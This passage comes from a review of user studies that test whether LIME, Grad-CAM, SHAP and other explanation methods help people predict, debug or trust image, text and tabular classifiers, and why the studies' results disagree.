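Despite the 71.2% on birds, workers were no better than chance at finding the true species when the network was wrong, though they could still identify its prediction about half the time. They probably used the maps to see which class the network favoured, and took that class to be the true one. The researchers had scaled the four maps together, which preserved differences in brightness, so workers may often have picked the brightest map. Doing so would lead them to the true class only when the network's prediction was correct.

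A developer who looks at a single heatmap, scaled on its own, doesn't even have this comparison. The test is also artificial because it withholds the class names, which real users would have. It isolates what the heatmap contributes, whereas the study by Nguyen and colleagues tests whether the heatmap helps someone who also knows the label and the confidence score. Grad-CAM did little to expose errors in either setting.

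*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE*'s rating questions, arguing that fine-grained ratings are unreliable because people differ in how they quantify vague concepts. The criticism is aimed mainly at HIVE's tests of methods that compare image parts with stored examples. It applies less to the choice between four heatmaps, where workers picked a class and the answer was either right or wrong.

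Workers still valued having explanations. Before switching to a model without explanations, they wanted it to be an average of 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. Their ratings of how well they understood the methods fell slightly after they learned their scores, and several had expected to do better.

### Confidence and accuracy in later studies

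Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in three stages. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw either a heatmap or a written explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose significantly after the explanation.

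In a separate experiment with 100 people, adding heatmaps, written explanations or probabilities did not significantly improve on showing the AI's answer alone. Each group had only 20 people, so the experiment could have missed small benefits. The heatmaps were made by covering parts of the puzzle, not with Grad-CAM. *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) reports a similar split on a medical task, where people accepted or rejected the alignment of two images. Estimated accuracy was 68% with explanations and 71% with the AI's advice alone, but people rated the version with explanations as more trustworthy and helpful.

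The result was different for text-based logic questions, where Cohen and colleagues found that explanations from a language model raised people's accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. Readers can check each step of a written argument against the question, but they can't check a heatmap that way. People given these explanations still corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers.

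## LIME on text and tables, retested (2020 to 2026)

The workers who chose between newsgroup classifiers could see LIME's explanations as they decided. Later researchers tested whether people learn enough from such explanations to predict or manipulate a model afterwards. They found no clear benefit from LIME on text, but it helped in two small experiments on tables, where each case is a row of values such as age and occupation. One of those experiments used a question that LIME is unusually well suited to answer.

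### Predicting a model before and after seeing explanations

Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks. One labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The study compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME, and each student worked with one kind at a time.

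In the forward simulation test, students studied 16 examples with the true labels and the network's predictions, then predicted the network's answers for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. They never saw explanations for the new cases.

These explanations would have revealed the answer, because the LIME display included LIME's own estimate of the network's output. *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024) reports that people guessed a hate-speech model's predictions at least 12.9% more accurately when explanations from LIME or two other methods stayed visible beside the text. They may have understood the model better, or the highlighted words may only have revealed its predictions.

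In the counterfactual simulation test, students predicted how the network would respond to an edited version of a case. They saw the original case, its true label and the network's prediction for it, along with the edited version. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original prediction. The explanation could stay on the screen in this test because it didn't cover the edited version.

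Hase and Bansal also balanced right and wrong predictions, as Colin and colleagues later did with the huskies. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the prediction.

| | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations, all students | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| Change with LIME, in percentage points | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| 95% interval | −8.6 to +10.6 | +2.4 to +20.1 |
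| p-value | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| Average rating of LIME, from 1 to 7 | 4.78 | 5.36 |

LIME's gain on the income records was the only clear improvement among the ten combinations of method and dataset. With ten comparisons, though, there is about a 13% chance of getting at least one p-value of 0.014 or lower even if no method worked. Each LIME figure also probably comes from only three or four students, because once at least three people had completed the tests for each combination, the researchers assigned everyone else to a display that combined several methods.

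Seeing the same cases twice could also have raised accuracy, but it should have done so in every group. The other four displays raised accuracy on the income records by only 0.3 to 5.3 points, so repetition alone probably doesn't account for LIME's 11-point gain.

Hase and Bansal say that LIME improved both forward and counterfactual simulation on tables, but their published gain for tables combines the two tests. They report the tests separately only with the datasets combined. LIME's gain is then 5.7 points in the forward test and 5.3 in the counterfactual test, and neither is significant.

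The result for film reviews is also uncertain, since the interval includes a gain of ten points. The difference between LIME's effects on tables and on text has an approximate interval of −3 to +23 points, so the study doesn't establish that LIME works better on tables. A plausible reason it might is that every income record has the same columns. A student who learns that education matters a lot can use this for the next person, but knowing the weight of "funny" doesn't help with a review that doesn't contain the word.

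LIME can also miss the words that matter within a single review. The network gave a positive label to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". LIME assigned weights below 0.04 to five of the words and 0.91 to the constant, which suggests that changing those five words would make little difference. But when the researchers replaced three of them, "bittersweet", "rich" and "human", with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid", the label flipped to negative.

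Students rated each explanation by how well it showed why the system "thought what it did", and they gave LIME the highest average of the five methods on both datasets, including the one where it raised accuracy by only one point. In the counterfactual test, the researchers checked whether students were more often right about cases whose explanations they had rated highly. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on income records. These intervals don't rule out a useful relationship, but they don't justify using ratings in place of a test.

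Some students said it was hard to remember what they had learned from the examples, which they couldn't consult while predicting. Colin and colleagues, by contrast, let participants look back at the training photos in their husky test. The students' difficulty remembering could have hidden some benefit of LIME on text, and the next study tried to avoid this problem.

### Editing reviews to change a classifier's answer

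In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), 173 Mechanical Turk workers tried to manipulate classifiers that detect fake hotel reviews. People can tell fake reviews from real ones only about 60% of the time, while the classifiers were right almost 90% of the time. The workers therefore had few expectations about which words should matter.

For each review, a worker first guessed the classifier's answer. The worker then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the classifier's confidence or change its answer, without changing what the review said about the stay. For example, workers could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not make up a complaint about unfriendly staff. The screen showed the classifier's new confidence after each edit. Workers practised on 20 reviews with highlighted words and were tested on ten without highlights. One test review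 followed every two practice reviews, so that workers had less to remember.

The table shows the results for BERT, a neural language model fine-tuned for this task. Each group had about 25 workers. The guesses come from both practice and test reviews, since workers always guessed before seeing any highlights.

| Help during practice | Correct guesses | Average drop in confidence at test | Answers changed at test |
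|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| Weights of a linear imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| Weights and a word list | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

None of the displays made workers significantly better at guessing BERT's answers. LIME didn't help with editing either. Arora and colleagues estimate its effect on the drop in confidence at −2.9 points, with an interval from −8.6 to +2.8, so a large benefit is unlikely.

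Poor memory can't explain this, because LIME users did no better than the group without explanations even during practice, when the highlights were on the screen. They did pay attention to the highlights, choosing one of the top fifth of highlighted words 67% of the time when they first replaced a word in a review. But edits to these words lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to the words that other methods highlighted.

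The most successful display came from a much simpler model. The researchers had BERT classify about 13,700 more hotel reviews and trained a linear model to imitate its answers. The linear model agreed with BERT on 88% of these reviews. One group of workers saw words highlighted by their weight in the linear model. Another group also saw the 20 words that counted most towards each class, and changed BERT's answer in nearly a third of the test reviews. With the highlights alone, the improvement was not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

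LIME also fits a linear model, but a new one for every review. A worker has to compare many explanations to learn which words matter in general, while the list shows those words directly and is easy to remember. About 18% of the insertions at test contained a word from the list. Submodular pick might have helped workers who saw LIME explanations, as it did on the newsgroup posts, but Arora and colleagues didn't combine it with LIME.

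They also tested weights on a linear classifier, for which the explanation was exact. During practice, workers who saw the weights managed to change 36.7% of the classifier's answers, compared with 8.2% for workers who did not. At test, with the weights removed, the rates were 16.0% and 15.0%, so even an exact explanation had taught workers little that they could use without it. The average drop in confidence was still three points larger for workers who had practised with the weights, a difference reported as significant at the 0.05 level in the paper's text but only at 0.1 in its results table.

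### Choosing the better of two models, with a placebo

Two other studies again had people choose between a better and a worse model, and added placebo explanations. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) showed people the same text with highlights from two networks that had given it the same label, and asked which network was more reasonable. They compared LIME and six other methods with two placebos that highlighted random words or phrases. One pair of networks classified product reviews, and the other sorted scientific abstracts by field. They concluded that no method performed impressively. Their weaker networks had trained too briefly or on too narrow a range of topics, so they had no planted clue as easy to dismiss as "Posting".

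In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) ran a much larger experiment on tables, with 796 Mechanical Turk workers. They modelled the task on the LIME paper's choice between classifiers, but tested SHAP instead of LIME. For tables, SHAP takes the difference between a prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features.

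The models predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings in New York. One model in each pair was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. The Los Angeles model scored higher on held-out listings from its own city but worse on the New York test set. Workers made ten choices, and for each they saw one listing with both models' predictions, their errors and a bar chart of the most important features. The placebo chart showed random numbers. Two more groups saw the weights of linear models fitted with ridge regression, which keeps all weights small, or with Lasso.

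| Correct choices | Random numbers (placebo) | Ridge regression | Lasso | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 features | 49.5% | 55.1% | 54.1% | 52.6% |
| 27 features | 60.2% | 46.7% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Overall | 54.8% | 50.9% | 54.2% | 61.6% |

People who saw SHAP explanations with 27 features were right 69.5% of the time, which is almost 20 points better than guessing but about nine points better than the 60.2% scored by people who saw random numbers as a placebo. With 19 features, SHAP's advantage over the placebo was about three points. Dinu and colleagues suggest that the placebo group chose the model with the smaller error on the listing, which would have been right in six of the ten cases, although the instructions warned against relying on this.

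Even these gains may not come entirely from the charts, because some pairs of models were much easier to tell apart than others. With 27 features, the models behind the SHAP charts had test scores of 0.65 and 0.29. The ridge models with 19 features scored 0.448 and 0.440, so neither was much better than the other. Dinu and colleagues are right to call the benefit marginal, but we can't use their experiment to rank the methods, and it provides no direct evidence about LIME.

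### Simulated users and a task that suits LIME

The LIME paper used simulated users that followed a fixed rule. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) revived the idea with simulated users that learn. The researchers train a small neural network on the information a person would see, such as a record and its explanation, together with the correct answers. If the network does well on new questions, the information must contain the answer in some form. They propose this as a low-effort way to decide which explanations to test on people.

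The researchers then compared the simulated users with real ones. In the task where LIME did best, Mechanical Turk workers saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and said whether the price would rise if the piece were longer. Each of the four groups had 20 workers, who answered 15 practice questions with feedback and 15 test questions without it.

| Display | Simulated user after 1,000 examples | People |
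|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |

(A GAM, or generalised additive model, gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results.)

LIME's lead over each of the other groups was statistically significant, but the task was close to ideal for it. The prices came from models trained on formulas of this form, where $h$ is the height, $l$ the length, and $h^*$ and $l^*$ are constants that differ from question to question:

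$$\text{price} = 30 \pm \bigl[(h-h^*)^2 - (l-l^*)^2\bigr]$$

With a plus sign, the price is highest when the length equals $l^*$. Suppose $l^*$ is 13 and the piece's length is 13.5. Making it longer lowers the price, so LIME's linear model, fitted close to this point, has a negative weight for length. SHAP compares the piece with the average one. If the other lengths are spread evenly from 8 to 18, 13.5 is close to the best value, so SHAP gives length a contribution of about +8. LIME's sign answers the question, while SHAP's is misleading here.

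The setting also made LIME easy to use. There were only two features, because people in pilot studies had struggled with three or more. The explanation stayed on the screen during the test, and the feedback let workers discover what the sign meant. Every question involved a different model, so workers couldn't memorise one or rely on what they knew about furniture. LIME users were still right only 69.4% of the time, although a simple rule would have given them nearly every answer. Their scores varied widely, and Chen and colleagues think many of them, but not all, found the rule.

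In another task, people looked for a fault in the data behind an income model, where the average age had replaced the real ages of some high earners. LIME users were right 48.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for SHAP users and 40.7% for people who saw only predictions. The difference between LIME and predictions alone was not statistically significant. LIME therefore helped people answer a question about the slope at one point, but not find a pattern across a thousand records.

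Chen and colleagues also report that their simulated users reproduce the success that *Evaluating Explainable AI* found for LIME on income records. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the simulated user scored 100% after receiving LIME's explanation of the record it had to predict, including LIME's estimate of the output. The students were not shown such an explanation in the forward test, and the human figure of 81.9% also includes the counterfactual test.

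Researchers have since tried large language models as simulated users. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) showed language models examples of a text classifier's predictions, with or without explanations from LIME and other methods, and asked them to predict the classifier's answers for new texts. Explanations made little difference, apparently because the language models mostly classified the texts themselves. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the class names, although half of the classifier's answers were wrong.

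Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" let an "explanation" that only revealed which class each label stood for beat all the real concept-based explanations in the test. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an "explanation" as a control, and using more cases that the classifier gets wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses a trained model's score to approximate how useful explanations are to people, and gives that model explanations for the test cases too.

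### Trust in models that discriminate

The studies so far mostly scored people's answers, but two recent experiments also measured trust, using models that treated people unfairly. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 818 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw seven decisions by a model that recommended loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Each survey used a different chart to explain the decisions.

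In the main comparison of six charts, participants understood LIME's bar chart best. The researchers put the same contribution values into all the charts, using SHAP's order of features by default, so this result is about the chart's layout. The comprehension questions asked for the model's decision and the factors behind it, which a clear chart shows directly. They didn't test whether people could predict new decisions. The study also had no group without explanations.

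People who understood the model better trusted it slightly less (a correlation of −0.28), apparently because they had noticed the bias. Kaufman and colleagues then changed the chart or the model in three follow-up experiments. The effects are in standard deviations.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding exact values to a chart | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Using a fairer model | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
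| Making the bias less noticeable in the chart | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the first row, lower trust is a good result because people understood a biased model better. Trust rose in the other two rows, but the rise was justified only for the fairer model. A researcher who looked only at the trust scores would count the change in the third row as an improvement, although it just hid the problem.

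In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) raised trust in a model without saying anything false. The model predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam (the licensing exam for lawyers) and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

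The 83 participants judged whether eight candidates would pass. All saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and some information about where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw these plus charts of the candidate's scores and the real results of similar candidates. The extra information was correct but could not help participants discover the rule.

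People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. A larger share of their mistakes came from following the model. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group with the least information. In that group, 12 of 28 people mentioned problems with race or gender in their comments, more than in either of the other groups.

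If trust had been the measure of success, the most misleading display would have scored best. But the experiment doesn't show that attribution explanations have this effect, because Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importances, which would have exposed the model's reliance on race and gender. A fourth group shown LIME's weights could have tested whether an attribution explanation lowers trust in such a model, even alongside all the irrelevant charts.

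## Why the early and later studies disagree

The benefit in the later experiments ranged from large on huskies and wolves to none on foxes. Müller found similarly mixed results in the 2024 review of 68 user studies from 52 publications. All 68 measured how heatmaps affect people's performance on a task, not just their opinions.

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared showing people heatmaps with showing them no explanation. Among these, 26 (55%) reported a benefit, 33 (70%) reported no effect and 14 (30%) reported harm. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes, for instance for different kinds of image. At least 12 studies must have reported both a benefit and no effect, which means that much of the disagreement is within single studies.

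Explanations helped most consistently when people were looking for a fault or bias in the model. Müller cites eight publications for this, including the LIME paper, but the evidence is weaker than it may appear. Two of the publications report interviews with professional developers. Of the six experiments, only the husky rerun by Colin and colleagues and the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues collected new data from a separate condition without explanations. Müller also cites the 2020 and 2022 studies of dog-breed classifiers as evidence that heatmaps made people more willing to recommend a sound model. But the 2020 study had no condition without explanations, and in the 2022 study SmoothGrad raised the sound model's median rating only among participants who had read the warning.

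Müller separates tasks about the model, such as predicting its answer, from tasks about the image, such as naming a bird. Heatmaps helped more often with tasks about the model, and mostly when the model was wrong. They rarely helped people classify images, even professionals working with images from their own field. In one medical study, heatmaps made doctors more accurate when the disease was present but led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. However, people who saw heatmaps while learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a later test.

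Müller applied no quality filter, and only 53% of the studies reported statistical analyses of performance. The studies were also counted without regard to effect or sample size, so one with six people per group counts as much as one with sixty. Small studies often miss real effects, which makes "no effect" look more common than it is. The distinction between the two kinds of task is also unclear, as Müller acknowledges. Nguyen and colleagues asked people to accept or reject a network's label, which Müller classified as a task about the image. Classifying it as the other kind would add a null result to the more successful group. Finally, 39 of the studies used Grad-CAM and only seven used LIME, and Müller left out text and tabular data.

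### The cases side by side

The table lists the main experiments from the earlier sections. "Sound model" includes the better of two models.

| Experiment | Compared with | Sound model shown | Told what to look for | Outcome | Shortcut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup classifiers, LIME (2016) | Another explanation method | Yes | Only a hint | Choice of model | Odd words, easy to see | 89% right with submodular pick |
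| Husky or wolf, LIME (2016) | Same people beforehand | No | No | Naming the snow; trust | Large background | 25 of 27 named snow, up from 12; trust fell from 10 to 3 |
| Two networks, Guided Grad-CAM (2017) | No group, but both networks gave the same answers | Yes | No | Rating of reliability | None planted | 1.27 on a scale from −2 to 2 |
| Captions on photos (2018) | Guessing | Yes | Yes | Whether caption or image mattered more | Visible caption | 52% right, guessing 50% |
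| Dog breeds on new backgrounds (2020) | No group | Yes | No | Recommending the model | Large background | Median 2 for the faulty model and 4 for the sound one, with two of three heatmaps |
| Tags, stripes and blur (2022) | No-explanation group | Yes | Half of them | Recommending the model | Visible tag and stripes, faint blur | Faulty model: median 3 with SmoothGrad, 4 without (no warning) |
| Black border (2022) | Guessing | Yes | Yes | Whether the border mattered | Visible border | 63.7% right with Grad-CAM, guessing 50% |
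| Husky or wolf, rerun (2022) | No-explanation and placebo groups | No | No | Predicting the model | Large background | 82.5% with Grad-CAM, 61.6% without |
| Foxes (2022) | No-explanation and placebo groups | No | No | Predicting the model | None planted | 53.7% with Grad-CAM, 59.9% without |
| Accepting a label (2021) | No-explanation and placebo groups | Does not apply | No | Judging a prediction | None planted | ImageNet: 72.6% with Grad-CAM, 72.4% without |
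| Bus detectors (2023) | No-explanation group | Yes | No | Choice of model | None, but the errors were visible | 67% to 69% with Grad-CAM, 68% without |
| Film reviews and income records, LIME (2020) | Same people beforehand | No | No | Predicting the model | None planted | +1 point on reviews, +11 on records |
| Editing hotel reviews, LIME (2021) | No-explanation group | No | No | Lowering the model's confidence | None planted | 6.1 points with LIME, 9.2 without |
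| Furniture prices, LIME (2022) | No-explanation group | Does not apply | No | Direction of a price change | None planted | 69.4% with LIME, 48.6% without |

Two differences in design explain more of these results than the others do, though no single difference explains them all. One is whether the highlighted place reveals the feature, and the other is how much people can work out without the display.

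### Missing comparison groups

Neither the LIME paper nor the Grad-CAM paper had a no-explanation group, and comparing users' scores only with chance can make a useless explanation look helpful. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps did much better than chance on ImageNet, but so did people who saw no heatmaps. In the husky rerun, Grad-CAM users scored 32.5 points above chance but only 20.9 points above people without explanations, so over a third of the apparent gain came from what people could work out on their own.

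Missing comparison groups can't explain the whole disagreement, since the other 20.9 points of benefit remained when Colin and colleagues added both a no-explanation group and a placebo. Studies without such groups can also have disappointing results. Kim and colleagues and Achtibat and colleagues compared people's performance only with guessing, and people did little better than guessing with most of the single heatmaps tested.

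Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design should also have made the explanations look more helpful than they were, yet they found a gain of only one point for LIME on film reviews. The early papers may well have overstated the benefit because they lacked comparison groups, but adding these groups doesn't always remove the benefit.

### Trust and preference in place of knowledge

People can like or trust an explanation that doesn't help them. The votes for Grad-CAM++ and SS-CAM are an extreme case, because no answer could be wrong. Hase and Bansal's students rated LIME highest of five methods on film reviews, where it hardly improved their predictions. In the border experiment, workers with Integrated Gradients were the most confident but did no better than chance.

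This criticism applies much less to the original LIME and Grad-CAM studies, because their tasks all had right answers: choosing between newsgroup classifiers, saying how the husky classifier worked and rating two networks. When Ribeiro and colleagues measured trust in a bad classifier, it fell, as it should have.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared opinions, performance and mathematical scores in one experiment. They randomly assigned 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology to Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photos with heatmaps and estimated how often the network classified that class correctly. They then predicted which of six more photos the network would classify correctly.

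| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the heatmaps, from 1 to 5 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong answers on the new photos | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best score on seven mathematical measures | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Users' opinions didn't distinguish the methods. Grad-CAM users estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than the other two groups, and made significantly fewer mistakes on the new photos than LIME users. But Guided Backpropagation scored best on most of the mathematical measures, such as how much the network's score falls when the highlighted pixels are removed. Kares and colleagues had also predicted, in a plan registered before they collected data, that people would do best with Guided Backpropagation.

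Grad-CAM's lead is small, and the way its heatmap was displayed may account for part of it. The photo was clearly visible beneath the Grad-CAM heatmap, faint beneath LIME's and absent from the Guided Backpropagation picture, although every group also saw the original photo above. The study also had no group that worked without an explanation, so it can't show that any of the heatmaps helped. Kares and colleagues describe the error rates as only slightly better than chance, but participants might have done better by answering "correct" every time. The network, a ResNet-50, classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photos correctly, so if the test photos were typical, that strategy would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time.

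Kares and colleagues also checked whether the mathematical scores predicted people's errors from class to class. Of the 21 combinations of measure and method, 12 had a statistically significant link, but in seven of these a better score went with larger errors. Each link was calculated from only 12 classes, so these results are weak evidence. Two measures of heatmap conciseness ranked the three methods in exactly opposite orders, which suggests that the researchers interpreted one of them backwards. Still, the mismatch between scores and performance agrees with what Colin and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues had found.

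### Shortcuts that are easy to see

The shortcuts in the LIME paper were easy to recognise and dismiss, which may have made the task unusually easy. Several later results fit this explanation. Grad-CAM helped with the huskies, where the shortcut covered much of the photo. People with SmoothGrad rated the faulty dog-breed classifier lower in the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, where the shortcut was a whole background, than in their 2022 study, where it was a tag, stripes or blur. A 2021 study by Zhou and colleagues also found attribution methods ineffective for shortcuts that are hard to see.

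The results for text follow the same pattern. People using LIME did well with newsgroup posts full of odd header words, but LIME didn't help people edit hotel reviews, where the words useful to the classifier look ordinary.

The caption and border experiments fit this explanation less well. Both features were visible and easy to name, and the researchers had told people to check them, yet people judged the captions correctly only 52% of the time. Advance knowledge doesn't explain the pattern either. Nobody told participants in the husky study about the snow, and the warning in the 2022 study didn't widen the gap between ratings of the sound and faulty models.

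The size of the feature may explain part of the difference, because a patch of colour over a snowy field is hard to confuse with one over the animal. The tasks also differed. People in the husky tests had to discover which feature the classifier used, whereas the caption workers already knew the feature and had to decide whether a network was one of those that relied on it.

### False alarms and conspicuous features

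The husky tests didn't include a classifier that ignored snow, so a heatmap that always marked snow, whether or not the classifier used it, would have done well. Studies that measured false alarms found many. In the border experiment, Grad-CAM's users said the border had affected the prediction in 47.4% of the cases where it hadn't.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) argue that heatmaps mostly mark what is conspicuous, whether or not it carries information about the class. They trained networks on three versions of a set of 4,800 cat photos and 4,800 dog photos. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so a network could use it as a shortcut for telling them apart. In the second, half the photos of each animal had the watermark, so it was useless as a clue. The third had no watermarks.

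The researchers confirmed that the networks trained on the first version used the watermark as a shortcut. The networks' AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of dogs above cats and 0.5 for a random one, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

They then tested five attribution methods on every test photo, with and without the watermark, and calculated the relative importance of the watermarked area:

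$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average importance inside the watermark area}}{\text{average importance over the whole photo}}$$

A ratio of 2 means that pixels in this area were on average twice as important as pixels in the photo as a whole. For all three kinds of network, the ratios centred around 2 for photos with a watermark and about 1 for the same photos without it. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether it had been a shortcut or a useless feature during training explained only 2% to 3%. The highest ratios came from networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

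Clark and colleagues also reversed the numbers that encode brightness, so that bright pixels had low values. The photos looked the same and the networks learned about as well, but three of the five methods now assigned less importance to the area when the watermark was present. This happened whether or not the watermark had been useful in training, which is strong evidence that these methods respond to the raw pixel values.

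Clark and colleagues recommend re-examining earlier successes, since a method may highlight a shortcut only because the shortcut is visually prominent. Their main example is a 2019 demonstration in which Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, applied to a classifier of horses and cars, highlighted a photographer's watermark in the images. Their recommendation is reasonable for the husky experiments too, because snow is bright and the studies had no classifier that worked properly for comparison.

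But Clark and colleagues did not test LIME or Grad-CAM, and there are reasons to expect both to depend more on the model. LIME measures how the output changes when a patch of the image is removed, so a bright patch that the model ignores should get little weight. When researchers randomised a network's weights in 2018, Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed, at least on most measures. In the husky rerun, the placebo heatmaps marked whatever stands out to the eye and didn't help, although what stands out in a photo of a wolf may often be the animal and not the snow.

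The watermark was also a weaker shortcut than the snow. Networks trained with it still scored 0.86 on photos without one, so they must have learned a good deal about the animals. Heatmaps might distinguish more clearly between a network that relies almost entirely on a shortcut and one that doesn't.

The lack of a sound model for comparison can't explain every early success, because the workers in the newsgroup study saw a better classifier next to the worse one. In the 2020 study, people also rated the sound dog-breed classifier two points higher than the faulty one for two of the three types of heatmap, although the unusual backgrounds in the photos may have contributed to the difference.

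### Predictions that already give the answer

An explanation adds little when people can reach the right answer from the predictions. This explains much of the disagreement about choosing between models. People could tell from the predictions that the bus detector was faulty, but the predictions did not help them in the newsgroup experiment or in rating the two networks. Nguyen and colleagues showed everyone the predicted label and the network's confidence, which may also have limited how much a heatmap could add.

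The husky rerun is harder to explain this way, because people could have worked out the snow rule from the photos and predictions alone, yet Grad-CAM still raised their scores. Evidently, people can have enough information to find a rule and still not notice it in a few minutes, and a heatmap can help by drawing their attention to the right part of the photo.

The caption and border experiments are exceptions in the opposite direction. The predictions gave people almost no help, so the heatmaps could have made a large difference, but most made very little.

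### Knowing where but not what

Müller concludes that heatmaps help when seeing which part of an image a model relies on is enough to tell which feature it uses. Colin and colleagues explained the contrast between the huskies and the foxes similarly. Müller's conclusion also fits a study by Chu and colleagues, in which heatmaps didn't help people estimate the age of faces and distorted heatmaps were no worse than normal ones. Although people already know to look at the face, they don't know how to turn wrinkles into an age.

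If this explanation is right, adding information about the "what" should help. Müller found six publications, including the one with the border experiment, that combined heatmaps with concepts or example images. In all six, the combination worked better than heatmaps alone. Müller cautions that researchers often design such comparisons to show the advantages of their own new method.

Other results suggest that knowing what a marked feature is isn't always enough. CRAFT, one of these combined displays, didn't help people with the fox images. And when a heatmap marked a caption, the feature was obvious, but people still couldn't tell whether the network relied on it.

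LIME's results on text are the clearest exception to Müller's explanation. A highlighted word shows both the location and the feature, but workers with LIME were no better at editing hotel reviews than workers without it. They may have needed to know how a word's effect changes with context, or which words matter across many reviews. Müller's explanation therefore works best for images in which one distinct feature determines the answer.

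### Differences in expertise

Participants' expertise does not explain the disagreement well. The students in the 2016 husky experiment had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, whereas at least 62% of the studies in Müller's review used laypeople. But the newsgroup workers had no background in machine learning and did very well, and the crowd workers in the husky rerun learned the snow rule with Grad-CAM's help.

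Technical training didn't guarantee good results in the later studies either. The participants in the bus experiment had some experience with machine learning, and those in the study by Kares and colleagues had technical degrees. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a few machine-learning experts, and the experts who used Grad-CAM judged only 68.0% of the predictions correctly.

This evidence can't rule out a benefit for experienced developers. Only two studies in Müller's review examined AI expertise directly. In one of them, which used a realistic search for bugs, experts relied on heatmaps more than less experienced participants did. That doesn't show they found more bugs, but a short session with photos of foxes may be a poor test of what developers can do with heatmaps.

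### What the later studies may have missed

Some of the later null results may be due to weak experiments. The bus experiment by Im and colleagues had five to seven people in each group, so it could easily have missed a useful gain. The brief training may also have been a problem, since many participants didn't understand even the maps that contained the answers.

Crowd workers may also have little reason to study an explanation carefully, and Colin and colleagues excluded 37% of the people they recruited. But short training and low pay can't explain why Grad-CAM helped with huskies and not with foxes, because the procedure was the same for both. Some null results are also fairly precise. The ImageNet results from Nguyen and colleagues are consistent with a gain of at most about four points from Grad-CAM.

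A more basic problem is deciding which tasks are a fair test. *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, by Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, argues that researchers disagree about what heatmaps are for, which makes them hard to evaluate. The LIME paper claimed that explanations help people choose between models, decide what to trust, improve a bad model and gain insight into its behaviour. It didn't claim that people could later predict a model's answers from memory or rewrite a review to change its classification. Failures on these tasks show limits to what LIME can teach people, but don't directly contradict the original claims.

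Other tests are harder to dismiss because they resemble the original uses of LIME and Grad-CAM. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed using explanations to decide whether to trust a single prediction, which is close to what Nguyen and colleagues tested with Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM to analyse why a network made mistakes, so it was reasonable to test whether heatmaps help people understand why a network confuses two kinds of fox.

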